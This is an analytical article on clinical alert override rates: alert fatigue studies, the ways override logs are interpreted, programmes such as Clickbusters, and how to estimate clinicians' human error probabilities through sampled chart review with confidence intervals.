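In *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020) followed 993 doctors at a large Seoul hospital for 18 months. As in the study by Yoo and colleagues, the alerts were passive and an unchanged order counted as an override. The doctors overrode 61.9% of 2.7 million alerts. The override rate began to rise after about a year, and the average doctor's rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve.

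Several details fit alert fatigue. The increase occurred throughout the hospital rather than in one group of doctors or one type of alert, and doctors who received more alerts had larger increases. But the software began producing more alerts at about the same time. If the additional alerts were less useful, doctors could have overridden a larger share of them without paying less attention. With the acceptance rates in the example above, a nine-percentage-point fall in precision alone would raise the override rate by 4.9 points.

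Cha and colleagues know of no major change to the software during the study, but they can't rule out a change in the alert rules, and the supplier updated its drug database every month. They also did not measure whether the overrides were appropriate, so their results fit either explanation, even with 18 months of data on the same doctors.

### The same physicians with more alerts

A better test keeps one alert the same and varies how many other alerts the clinician sees. *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022) did this with a depression alert at UCLA Health in Los Angeles. The alert appeared whenever a patient scored more than 4 on a standard depression questionnaire, and physicians could ignore it. The study covered 55,649 visits to 418 physicians between September 2017 and February 2021.

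At first, physicians responded to 50% to 60% of the depression alerts. In June 2019, the average number of other alerts during the same visits doubled from 0.6 to 1.2, and the response rate then gradually declined. Physicians were least likely to respond when they had seen many alerts of any kind (excluding medication alerts) in the previous 90 days:

| Alerts the physician saw in the previous 90 days | Adjusted chance of a response |
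|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 39.3% |
| 125 to 333 | 42.0% |
| 334 to 720 | 31.5% |
| More than 720 | 19.8% |

To check whether these differences arose because physicians who see many alerts are generally less responsive, Murad and colleagues repeated the analysis, comparing each physician's visits with that physician's other visits. The results were similar. The rule that triggered the alert also stayed the same, so a fall in the alert's precision is a less likely explanation than in the Seoul study.

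Other alerts during the same visit had a smaller effect. The adjusted chance of a response was 35.2% with no other alerts and 29.7% with three or more. The effect was clear only for physicians with a moderate number of recent alerts. Physicians who had seen the most may already have been ignoring so many that a few more made little difference.

This is fairly strong evidence of reduced attention, but it has gaps. The published model adjusts for many features of the physicians and patients, but the date isn't listed among the adjustments. The number of alerts increased over the study, so a physician's visits after heavy exposure would mostly be later ones, and something else may have changed by then. The decline began before a major software upgrade in November 2019 and the pandemic shutdown in March 2020, so neither can have started it.

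The study also counted any click on an option in the alert as a response, including a click to record that the patient was already receiving treatment. A physician who discussed depression with the patient and wrote it in the notes but clicked nothing would count as not responding. The study therefore shows that physicians used the alert less, but not that their patients received worse care.

### Ignoring alerts to save time

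Reduced attention can be a reasonable response to poor alerts. Suppose an alert takes ten seconds to read. A doctor spends about 33 seconds reading for each useful alert if 30% are useful, but nearly 17 minutes if only 1% are. A doctor who stops reading alerts when so few are useful may be using their time well, but will still override the occasional alert that was right.

Some clinicians describe deciding whether an alert is worth their attention. A clinician interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* often disagreed with the sepsis flag at a Boston hospital and said, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it." Another would tolerate false alarms if the danger was serious. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some doctors reported less fatigue from alerts they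 found useless, because they had stopped relying on them. These doctors might have very high override rates even though the alerts tired them less.

The UCLA result is different because physicians responded less to an alert whose trigger had not changed. They may have had good reason to ignore many of the other alerts, but the habit seems to have spread to this one. Alert fatigue is most likely to cause wrong overrides when the habit spreads in this way.

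### More reminders and repeated reminders

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for fatigue. Clinicians might have too much information to handle at once, or they might gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. The study used records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York between January 2010 and June 2013. These clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as those about vaccines, and 326,000 drug interaction and allergy alerts.

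Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. Those above the median accepted 15.8%, compared with 26.7% for those below it. After adjustment for other characteristics, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. The total number of patients or visits in a year had no clear association with acceptance, so a heavier caseload doesn't explain the pattern.

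The acceptance rate for reminders was also 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share that were repeats for the same patient within a year. For a typical clinician, 26.2% of reminders and 31.8% of drug alerts were repeats. The mix of first-time and repeated reminders could explain part or all of the lower acceptance. If clinicians accepted first-time reminders as often as before but never accepted repeats, replacing five points of first-time reminders with repeats would lower the overall rate by about 7%, which is within the study's confidence interval of 5% to 14%.

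Overrides could also cause the extra reminders, because a dismissed reminder can return. Suppose two doctors each see a patient four times in a year. One accepts a vaccine reminder on the first visit, so it doesn't return. The other dismisses it three times because the patient is unsure, then accepts it on the fourth visit. The second doctor has more reminders, more repeats and an acceptance rate of 25% instead of 100%, but nothing here suggests that this doctor stopped reading them.

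Ancker and colleagues compared averages for different clinicians, so this problem is hard to exclude. They also had no chart reviews and used repetition as a rough sign that an alert was uninformative. Fatigue could explain their results, but so could alerts that were less suitable for patients with complicated illnesses.

When clinicians had overridden the first drug alert for a patient, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats, compared with 58.4% when they had accepted the first. A doctor who overrides the same alert again may still have a good reason to keep the drug combination, or may be repeating a mistake. Reviewing repeats that appeared after a new test result or another change in the patient's condition would help distinguish these cases.

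The study found little sign that clinicians became used to a new reminder over time. Only six new reminders had enough data, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for just one of them. That reminder was for flu vaccination in patients over 65. Later in the season, more of those patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere, which would make the reminder less useful and the additional overrides reasonable.

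Other research gives some support to both explanations for fatigue. Ancker and colleagues cite a study of alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. They also cite a chart review of warfarin interaction alerts, in which inappropriate overrides were associated only with the number of less important alerts shown at the same time. The warfarin study is closer to a test of fatigue because reviewers judged whether each override was appropriate. But patients who trigger many alerts probably take more drugs, which also makes decisions about them harder.

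### Hours into a shift

A doctor's attention could also decline within a single shift, too quickly for most software changes to explain. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Nature Medicine* trial of SHAKED, an advice tool built on several language models. For four weeks, doctors in one of two parallel emergency units could use the tool. The trial included 1,138 patients across both units.

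Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open SHAKED by 28%. For a doctor who begins the shift with a 60% chance of opening it, the chance would fall to about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight. Use of the tool also fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks.

Yesil attributes the decline within a shift to exhaustion. Poor advice is an unlikely cause, since expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. But the summary gives no direct measure of tiredness, and doctors may also have had more patients waiting later in the shift. Some doctors may have been finishing the care of patients whose treatment they had already planned, and so needed less advice.

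The fall over four weeks is harder to interpret. Doctors may have learned that the tool's advice, even when correct, often repeated what they already knew. They were more likely to use the tool for radiology consultations, which suggests they chose cases where they expected it to help. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, so doctors had no obvious time saving to encourage them to keep using it.

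Not opening an optional tool also differs from overriding an alert, because the doctor never sees the advice. The trial is therefore evidence that use falls during a shift, but it can't show how often doctors reject good advice when they are tired. The TREWS logs offer closer evidence on that question, because clinicians dismissed more alerts on septic patients after 3 pm and overnight, but those results use the time of day rather than the hours each person had worked. Where shifts start at different times, a hospital could compare clinicians who are two hours into a shift with others who are ten hours in at the same time of day.

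### After a hospital removes alerts

If too many poor alerts cause fatigue, removing some should make clinicians pay more attention to the rest. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital retired irrelevant interaction alerts. Removing alerts that everyone overrides lowers the rate automatically, so the drop may not reflect greater attention. Suppose pharmacists override 930 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital removes 500, all of which they had overridden. They would then override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%, without responding differently to any alert.

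A rise in acceptance after better targeting has the same problem. *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System* describes software that sent alerts to pharmacists, who then advised physicians. After the software began to take drug doses into account, the share of alerts that pharmacists found relevant rose from 28.5% to 32.0%, and physicians' acceptance of the pharmacists' advice rose from 61.5% to 72.2%. The physicians may have received better advice, and pharmacists had already filtered the alerts, so the increase is weak evidence that alerts had been tiring the physicians.

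A hospital can prevent the change in mix from affecting the comparison by tracking only the alerts it keeps. In the example with 1,000 alerts, pharmacists accepted 70 (14%) of the 500 kept alerts before the hospital removed the rest. A higher acceptance rate for those alerts afterwards would suggest that attention had improved, especially if the rate rose more than it did among colleagues who still saw the full set. Reviewers would still have to check the charts, because pharmacists with more time might accept more wrong alerts as well as more right ones.

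## Does an override count against the clinician or against the advice?

If clinicians override an alert 90% of the time, a hospital could retrain them, remove the alert, or use the overrides to train software that gives better advice. Retraining makes sense if the overrides are mistakes, removal if clinicians are rejecting a poor alert, and training software if the overrides record what experts prefer. All three interpretations have supporters, and the override rate alone isn't enough to tell which one fits a given alert.

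Suppose an alert warns that a new drug may raise a patient's potassium to a dangerous level and advises a blood test within a week. In a year, clinicians accept it 100 times and override it 900 times.

| | If 5% of the alerts are right | If 80% of the alerts are right |
|---|---|---|
| Right alerts | 50 | 800 |
| Wrong overrides | 0 to 50 | 700 to 800 |
| Correct overrides | 850 to 900 | 100 to 200 |
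| Reasonable response | Narrow the alert or remove it | Keep the alert and find out why clinicians don't order the test |

If the alert's precision is 5%, removing it would spare clinicians hundreds of useless warnings, though up to 50 patients a year might miss a test they needed. If its precision is 80%, at least 700 of the overrides were mistakes, and removing the alert would hide them.

### Overrides as lapses

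Overrides count most strongly against clinicians when the alerts are good. Slight and colleagues studied alerts that specialists had already pruned, and reviewers still judged about a third of the sampled overrides inappropriate. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how poor alerts can contribute to such lapses by making overriding a habit, in which case the hospital has helped to cause the clinician's mistake.

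An override pattern can also look like a lapse if it depends on something unrelated to the patient. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, one alert tells clinicians that a patient has screened positive for suicidal thoughts and needs an immediate assessment. In *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) used software to find situations in which clinicians almost never accepted an alert. One resulting suggestion was to silence the suicide alert for clinicians who had logged in under a behavioural health department. Experts rejected this because the login department has no bearing on whether the patient needs an assessment, and they thought the clinicians might need retraining.

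Experts at the Mayo Clinic drew a different conclusion about a similar alert. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that nurses and other staff overrode 98% of 141,431 alerts about suicidal thoughts in six months. The experts blamed the alert's design, because a diagnosis such as depression on the patient's general problem list could trigger it even if the patient had come in for something else, and staff could not act on the advice from within the alert.

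Both explanations are plausible, and the Vanderbilt clinicians may have had a third reason, since behavioural health consultants might already have been there to assess the patient. To choose among them, someone would have to find out how many of these patients needed an assessment and didn't get one.

A hospital that treats overrides as lapses may try to make them harder, which can hurt patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites an alert that was almost a hard stop and caused clinically important delays in treatment.

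### Overrides as verdicts on the alert

Some alerts are so poorly targeted that training clinicians would not make them useful. *Clickbusters program takes on EHR alert fatigue* (VUMC, 2020) describes a Vanderbilt alert that urged anaesthetists to counsel patients about losing weight while the patients were under anaesthetic, and another that recommended referring patients to a programme that no longer existed. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Medication Alerts* similarly advises hospitals to keep reviewing low-value alerts that are frequently overridden and to consider removing, editing or demoting them.

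Vanderbilt's programme for doing this is called Clickbusters. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the hospital had 419 alerts before the programme began, which appeared 488,425 times a week. Clinicians accepted 1.5% of these appearances overall and 9.1% of the interruptive ones. Volunteers, most of them trained to build content in the record system, chose alerts to review. The programme asked them to look at cases where colleagues had not accepted the alert, check the medical evidence and discuss possible changes with the staff involved.

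In two rounds of about three months each, 24 participants reviewed 84 alerts. They left 32 unchanged, modified 42 and turned off 10. The changes cut alerts by 71,227 a week, after adjusting for changes in how often the unmodified alerts fired. McCoy and colleagues report a reduction of 15.43%, which adds the percentages for the two rounds. Measured against the original total, the reduction is 14.6%, about half of the programme's 30% goal. One unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness accounted for 57% of the reduction. The paper calls all the eliminated alerts "clicks", but fewer than one in ten of the hospital's alerts had been interruptive, so clinicians probably avoided far fewer actual clicks.

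The programme ranked alerts partly by a "burden" score, the number of times an alert appeared plus ten times the number of interruptive overrides. The flu vaccination alerts scored 39,740 + 10 × 6,681, or 106,550. A good alert that clinicians wrongly ignore gets the same score as a useless one. The score is a sensible way to choose which alerts to review, as long as the reviewers then judge the advice itself. However, participants earned points for designing, building and evaluating a change, so anyone who decided to keep an alert unchanged may have earned fewer.

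McCoy and colleagues measured how often alerts appeared and how often clinicians accepted them. They recommend watching related quality measures after a change but report no patient outcomes, so the results can't show whether the programme caused or prevented harm. The idea has spread anyway, and KLAS Research's *Clickbusters* (2025) describes a programme of the same name at Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey hospital group.

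Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, found that several reasons for suppressing alerts were questionable on safety grounds. They suggest investigating alternatives such as a less intrusive display for patients whose drug levels and other measurements stay within limits.

Clinicians may also override correct advice because the alert reaches the wrong person or comes too early. At the Mayo Clinic, staff overrode 99% of the alerts reminding doctors to verify the medications a patient was taking at home. A panel explained that the alert appears when a doctor opens the medication list before the pharmacist has finished checking it. Al Wahsh and colleagues include it among the hospital's eight most "malfunctioning" alerts, which they chose by number of overrides. The panel attributed four of the eight to regulatory requirements, which a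 hospital can't drop just because staff dislike them.

### Treating the override rate as a false-alert rate

*Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012) uses published override rates as a stand-in for the share of alerts that are wrong. The paper's tool learns from past patients which drugs and tests doctors usually order in a given situation, and raises an alert when a doctor does something unusual. If doctors order a test for 95% of similar patients, leaving it out gets an anomaly score of 0.95. The tool scores each decision against the patient's condition on two consecutive days and uses the lower score, so a decision triggers an alert only if it is unusual on both days.

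Fifteen physicians, working in groups of three, reviewed 222 of these alerts for heart surgery patients. A majority of the group found the alert useful in 121 cases (55%). This share ranged from 25% for the weakest alerts to 66% for the strongest. Hauskrecht and colleagues say that this compares favourably with drug alerts, assuming that published override rates of 49% to 96% "closely approximate false alert rates".

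The two rates are equal only if the acceptance rate equals the alert precision. In the four-cell table, this means that A + C equals A + B, so there must be as many wrong acceptances as wrong overrides. That was nearly true in the Seoul emergency department, yet doctors there overrode more than half of the relevant alerts. The red warnings in Penda's later Nairobi trial were far from meeting this condition, since clinicians rejected 23% of them outright but the expert panel considered only 4% unsafe or inappropriate.

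Hauskrecht and colleagues' tool flags an unusual decision as a possible error by the doctor, but they assume in their comparison that doctors who override alerts are usually right. They acknowledge that clinicians with alert fatigue may override useful alerts too.

### Overrides as training data

Clinicians often know things that an alert's designers overlooked, and a large log can bring that knowledge together. Liu and colleagues trained a model on almost 3 million Vanderbilt alerts from 2019 and 2020 to predict which ones clinicians would accept, then extracted simple rules for when to stop showing an alert. One rule was for a warning about giving anti-inflammatory painkillers to pregnant women. It would turn the warning off on the postpartum ward, where the patients have already given birth. Staff had made the same change themselves in August 2020.

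The software produced 1,727 candidate rules, each for a situation in which clinicians had accepted fewer than 2% of the alerts. Liu and colleagues classed 96 of the rules as helpful, which together would remove 9.3% of the alerts. Of those 96 rules, 76 fully or partly matched changes that the hospital had already made, and experts approved the other 20 in interviews. The matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because a hospital committee regularly reviewed alerts with low acceptance rates and may have been responding to the same overrides that the software analyzed. The study did not test how the changes affected patients.

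Liu and colleagues also describe an earlier model that could have hidden 54.1% of medication alerts while missing only 0.9% of those that clinicians accepted. This measure does not count a hidden alert as a miss if clinicians wrongly overrode it. If the potassium alert was right 80% of the time, the model could have hidden at least 700 correct warnings with no recorded misses.

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to learn from overrides without treating them all as correct. Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers. A doctor who rejects a recommendation and does something else also makes a choice, but she is an expert, her decision affects a real patient, and the outcome may become known later. If she adjusts the recommended dose instead of rejecting the drug, her response also indicates how close the advice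 was and which way to change it.

Their framework distinguishes five types of override:

| Type | Why the clinician overrides | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Knows something about the patient that isn't in the record | The patient information the tool uses |
| Judgement | Has the same information as the tool but disagrees | How the tool ranks treatments |
| Workflow | Agrees, but lacks the time, staff or equipment | Nothing; leave the override out of the training data |
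| Protocol | Must follow a local rule that conflicts with the advice | The tool's information about local rules |
| Capability | Lacks the skill or confidence to follow the advice | The tool's estimate of the clinician's skill, and perhaps the support it offers |

Clinicians don't label their overrides this way, so the software would have to infer each override's type from the clinician's past responses, what colleagues did, the alternative treatment and any stated reason.

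The capability type matters because a tool that learns from every override equally may stop giving correct advice that is difficult to follow. Singh and colleagues call this "suppression bias" and give the example of a heart failure drug that guidelines recommend. A nurse practitioner who has never started a patient on it may refer the patient to a cardiologist instead. If 35 of 50 clinicians do this, the tool could treat the drug as a poor choice and stop recommending it.

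To prevent this, Singh and colleagues give each clinician a capability score, κ, between 0 and 1 for each area of medicine. The clinician's responses are weighted in training by β₀ + β₁κ, where β₀ is a minimum weight and β₁ sets how much capability matters. Suppose the 35 clinicians who override have a score of 0.2 and the 15 who accept have a score of 0.9. If β₀ is 1 and β₁ is 5, the overrides have a total weight of 35 × 2 = 70 and the acceptances 15 × 5.5 = 82.5, which favours the drug. If β₁ is only 0.5, the totals are 38.5 and about 21.8, so the overrides outweigh the acceptances. The method therefore works only if β₁ is large enough relative to β₀, and Singh and colleagues don't propose values for either.

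The capability scores are also partly circular, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. The software scores clinicians by how well their responses match the treatment it already ranks as best, so a doctor who is right to disagree may get a low score and lose influence. Skilled clinicians who share a bad habit would gain influence. Singh and colleagues propose checking the trained model against patients' outcomes, but this requires separating the effects of a treatment from differences between the patients who did and didn't receive it.

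They also expect the method to benefit from a large volume of responses. As an illustration, they estimate that a clinician with 200 chronically ill patients would answer 400 to 600 recommendations a week. Clinicians with that many to answer may accept or reject a lot of them without much thought, and such responses are weak evidence of what an expert would prefer.

Singh and colleagues report no test of the framework, though they say validation is under way. They are based at Altitude and developed the framework through a live deployment under contracts that pay for patients' outcomes. They argue that such contracts produce the best training data, so they have a stake in the paper's conclusions.

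Singh and colleagues also warn that a tool can't correct itself once it stops giving a piece of advice. Clinicians can no longer accept or override the advice, so the log has no evidence that dropping it was a mistake, and the override rate may even improve. The same problem arises when a hospital retires an alert by hand. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally testing low-ranked recommendations and comparing the tool's advice with guidelines. A hospital could also keep a retired alert running silently and review the charts of some patients who would have triggered it. For the potassium alert, this would show how many of them needed the blood test and how many got it without a warning.

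## How can the logs be turned into human error probabilities?

A hospital can estimate human error probabilities from its alert log if reviewers check a random sample of both the overridden and the accepted alerts. A few hundred charts are enough for a rough figure. Without this review, the hospital knows how many times clinicians responded but not how many of those responses were errors.

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people fail at a task and identifies what makes them fail more often. Engineers developed much of it for nuclear power. *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024) describes a technique for nuclear control rooms, published in full in 1983, as arguably the first such method. Analysts still use the technique's numbers.

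Hospitals have been slow to adopt these methods. *Error Reduction in Medicine* (Lyons, Woloshynowych and colleagues, 2017) reviewed research up to about 2004 and found 134 related techniques. It judged 35 potentially useful in healthcare, where such analysis was rare. *On the application of Human Reliability Analysis in healthcare* (Sujan, Embrey and Huang, 2020) argues that clinicians and patients should take part in these analyses, and that researchers should test whether the benefits justify the cost.

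### Tasks, errors and conditions

The analyst starts by defining a task narrowly enough that two people would agree on whether someone had failed at it. "Responding to alerts" is too broad, because it covers both dangerous allergies and duplicate vitamins. For the potassium warning in the earlier example, the task could be to order a blood test within a week for a patient who needs one. Each such patient is then an opportunity for error, and a week without an order counts as an error.

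The estimated error probability can vary greatly with the definition of an error. In the 2025 Nairobi trial by Agweyu and colleagues, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and called the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 cases, which gives an error probability of 0.72. If only good warnings that clinicians ignored entirely and unsafe warnings that they followed in full count as errors, the same 1,000 warnings yield 215 errors and a probability of 0.22.

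The analyst also needs to know the conditions that raise or lower the error rate. According to Skogstad and colleagues, most methods take a standard value for a type of task and adjust it for the context. Suppose the standard probability of missing a warning is 0.02. If time pressure triples the risk and a badly designed screen doubles it, the adjusted probability is 0.12.

Analysts often borrow standard values from other industries. *KRAIL* (2024) describes IDHEAS-DATA, a set of 27 tables of human error data from the US nuclear regulator. Three of them give base error probabilities according to how familiar the situation is, how available and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) lists other influences in the same system, including interruptions, mental fatigue, staffing and screen design. *Estimating the impact of label design*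 applies a technique from the nuclear and chemical industries to drug administration.

A human error probability from a control room may not apply to a doctor facing a pop-up alert, so a hospital with millions of its own logged responses has good reason to want to use them. Few fields have similar data. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* reports a lack of human reliability data for laboratories, although one risk assessment estimated that a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail.

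| What the analysis needs | What the log provides | What the hospital must find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A defined task | The type of alert and the possible responses | Which action was right for the patient |
| Opportunities | The number of alerts shown | How many alerts were right, and how many patients needed an alert but got none |
| Errors | Nothing directly | Verdicts from chart review, or test cases with known answers |
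| Conditions | The time of day, the number of recent alerts and differences between groups | Tiredness, interruptions and what the clinician saw at the bedside |

Prescriptions that triggered no warning could matter more than those that did. Suppose a group of hospitals shows 10,000 potassium warnings in a year, on 200,000 prescriptions for drugs that can raise potassium. Reviewers read the charts for 300 of the 190,000 prescriptions without a warning and find no missed tests. The rate among all 190,000 could still be as high as about 1%, or 1,900 missed tests. An error probability from the alert log therefore applies only to patients whose clinicians saw a warning.

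### Reviewing 300 overrides and 100 acceptances

Suppose clinicians overrode 9,000 of the 10,000 potassium warnings and accepted 1,000. Reviewers draw 300 overrides and 100 acceptances at random. They judge 15 of the overrides wrong because the patient needed the test, and 20 of the acceptances wrong because the patient didn't.

This is a two-stage audit, in which the log first sorts all the alerts by response and reviewers then read a sample from each group. Each reviewed override represents 30 overrides in the log (9,000 / 300), and each reviewed acceptance represents 10. The 15 wrong overrides therefore scale up to 450, and the 20 wrong acceptances to 200. The rest of the four-cell table follows by subtraction:

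| | Accepted | Overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice right** | 800 | 450 | 1,250 |
| **Advice wrong** | 200 | 8,550 | 8,750 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Clinicians made 650 errors in 10,000 responses, an overall rate of 6.5%. They overrode right advice in 450 of 1,250 cases and accepted wrong advice in 200 of 8,750, so the human error probabilities are 0.36 and 0.023. The overall rate is less useful because it changes with the alert precision and gives a needless blood test the same weight as a missed one.

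Reading only the overrides would have shown that 95% of them were correct, but not that clinicians overrode 36% of the right advice.

A probability of 0.36 is high by the standards of other industries. *Modeling Impact of Human Errors on the Data Unavailability and Data Loss* (2018), a paper on computer storage, cites figures from space flight, air traffic control and nuclear power that usually fall between 0.001 and 0.1. The Seoul reviewers' figure of 54% for wrong overrides is even higher. One possible reason is that clinical warnings can be wrong seven times out of eight, a rate few control-room operators deal with.

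Reviewers should also record what the clinician finally did, because the logged response may be wrong. Suppose that in 8 of the 80 correct acceptances, the clinician clicked "accept" but never signed the test order. Each chart represents 10 alerts, so 80 alerts move from correct acceptances to wrong overrides. The probability of a wrong override rises from 36% to 42% (530 of 1,250).

The hospital can sample a different fraction of each group, as long as it knows each fraction. For example, it could review a larger share of overrides from night shifts and give each of those charts a smaller weight.

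### Confidence intervals and repeated alerts

The estimates from 400 charts are uncertain, mostly because the reviewers found only 15 wrong overrides. Another sample of 300 could easily have contained 10 or 20, and each one changes the estimated total by 30. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the audit, first for 400 independent alerts and then for alerts that come in groups from the same patients:

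| | Estimate | Independent alerts | Three alerts per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that were errors | 6.5% | 4.5% to 9.3% | 3.9% to 10.7% |
| Right advice overridden | 36% | 25% to 48% | 22% to 53% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 2.3% | 1.6% to 3.3% | 1.3% to 3.9% |

If reviewers read another 300 overrides and found errors at the same rate, the estimated range for the share of correct advice that clinicians overrode would narrow from 25–48% to about 28–45%.

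The last column matters because reviewers may prefer to sample patients instead of single alerts. They can judge all of a patient's alerts from one chart, but those verdicts will tend to be alike. A patient who needed a potassium test on Monday probably still needed it on Tuesday, so the second verdict adds little information.

The design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, measures this loss, where m is the number of reviewed alerts per patient and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same patient. With three alerts per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2. The 400 alerts then contain as much information as 200 independent ones, and the intervals become about 1.4 times as wide. If every verdict on a patient were identical, the design effect would be 3.

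Drawing single alerts at random from the whole log mostly avoids the problem, because two alerts for the same patient will rarely both appear in the sample. The interval then describes those 10,000 alerts. If a few patients or clinicians produced many of them, next year's error rate could differ by more than the interval suggests.

Repeated responses from one clinician can also make an estimated error probability less precise. The 289 overrides in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* came from only 35 prescribers, an average of about eight each. Even a correlation of 0.1 between verdicts on the same prescriber's overrides would multiply the variance of the estimate by about 1.7 (the design effect).

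Agweyu and colleagues allowed for a design effect of 2 when planning their review of the 2024 version of the Nairobi tool. Estimating a share of 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 independent records. The design effect doubles that to 1,500, the number they sampled.

### When reviewers disagree

The confidence intervals assume that every verdict is correct. When errors are rare, the estimate can be distorted if reviewers judge even a few correct overrides to be wrong. Suppose 5% of overrides were wrong, but reviewers missed a fifth of those and judged 3% of the correct ones to be wrong. They would call 6.85% of overrides wrong (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.03). The estimated number of wrong overrides would then be about 617 instead of 450, and the estimated wrong-override rate would be 44% instead of 36%.

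The hospital could reverse this calculation if it knew how often its reviewers made each kind of mistake. It can find out only by comparing their judgments with a better standard, such as a panel of senior doctors, although senior doctors also disagree with each other.

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large the disagreement can be. The study audited decisions that AI systems made on 300 hospital and teaching cases, not clinicians' responses to alerts. But its reviewers had a similar job, because they judged each decision by the evidence available at the time.

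In a pilot, ten people with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 decisions. They agreed only weakly about which decisions contained an error (kappa 0.28), even less about which could cause moderate or severe harm (0.16), and hardly at all about which were clinically unacceptable (0.04). A language model had already flagged all 50 as errors, which may have lowered these values, since kappa tends to be low when cases are similar. Even so, agreement this weak is a reason not to rely on one reviewer per chart.

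In the main study, three reviewers rated each decision and Chen and colleagues used the median. If the three differed widely or one of them disputed a critical treatment, a senior physician decided, which happened for 23% of decisions. The senior physicians also checked a random tenth of the rest and changed the verdict on validity or harm in only 2% of them, so the rule for choosing difficult cases seems to have worked reasonably well. These physicians were coauthors of the paper, but they could not see the language model's verdicts.

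The procedure is expensive. At the same rates, an audit of 400 alerts would take 1,200 first readings and about 120 senior ones.

A hospital can also use reviewers' disagreement to report how much its result depends on the standard. Suppose three reviewers read each of the 300 sampled overrides. All three call 8 wrong, at least two call 15 wrong, and at least one calls 30 wrong. With 800 correct acceptances in each case, the wrong-override rate is 23%, 36% or 53%, depending on how many reviewers must agree. That range is about as wide as the widest confidence interval in the table above, but reading more charts would not narrow it.

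In the study by Chen and colleagues, a language model rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% by the physicians' standard. Using the model alone to save time on chart review would have roughly doubled the apparent rate of potentially unsafe decisions.

A model can still help to choose which charts people read. Suppose it flags 1,000 of the 9,000 overrides as wrong. Reviewers find 45 errors in a sample of 150 flagged overrides and 3 in a sample of 150 unflagged ones. These rates imply 300 wrong overrides among the 1,000 flagged and 160 among the 8,000 unflagged. About a third of the errors would be in the unflagged group, so the hospital couldn't skip reviewing it.

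Training reviewers has a limited effect. All 30 physicians in the study by Agweyu and colleagues attended a half-day workshop and passed a test on 30 records, but one of them reported 10 of the study's 37 major safety concerns. A later check found that many of the 37 were matters of judgement. A second physician read only a tenth of the records, so most records had a verdict from only one reviewer.

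### Test cases, hidden alerts and later harm

A hospital can also add information to its log in ways that depend less on reviewers' opinions of past decisions. Each method answers a somewhat different question:

| Method | What it identifies | Main cost | Ethical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of overrides and acceptances | Wrong overrides and wrong acceptances in real care | Reviewers' time | Privacy, and a duty to act if a patient is still at risk |
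| Planted test cases | The same two probabilities under test conditions | Writing cases and taking clinicians away from patients | No false advice about real patients |
| Randomly hidden alerts | How much an alert changes the error probability | A large trial with checks on both groups | Acceptable only if it is unclear whether the alert helps |
| Links to later harm | How often injuries follow each response | Linked records for very many patients | Privacy, and a duty to tell injured patients |

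Planted cases are fictional patients written by the hospital, each with a warning attached. Some of the warnings are wrong on purpose, and experts agree on the right answer to each case before any clinician responds. If clinicians override 36 of 100 correct warnings, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of wrong overrides is 27% to 46%. This estimate is slightly more precise than the one from the audit of 400 charts, because all 100 cases are opportunities for a wrong override.

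Airports test screeners with planted cases during normal work. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then displays a message that it was a test. Hospitals can't easily copy this. A false warning on a real chart could harm the patient, and a fictional patient on a ward list would take staff time from real patients.

Researchers have therefore tested wrong advice in experiments. Chen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Susanne Gaube and colleagues as evidence that wrong AI advice can make clinicians less accurate. Such experiments differ from ward work in ways that affect the error rate. Clinicians know they are being watched, and they may see a much higher share of correct warnings than usual. If half of the test warnings are correct, compared with one in eight on the ward, clinicians may read them more carefully and override fewer of the correct ones.

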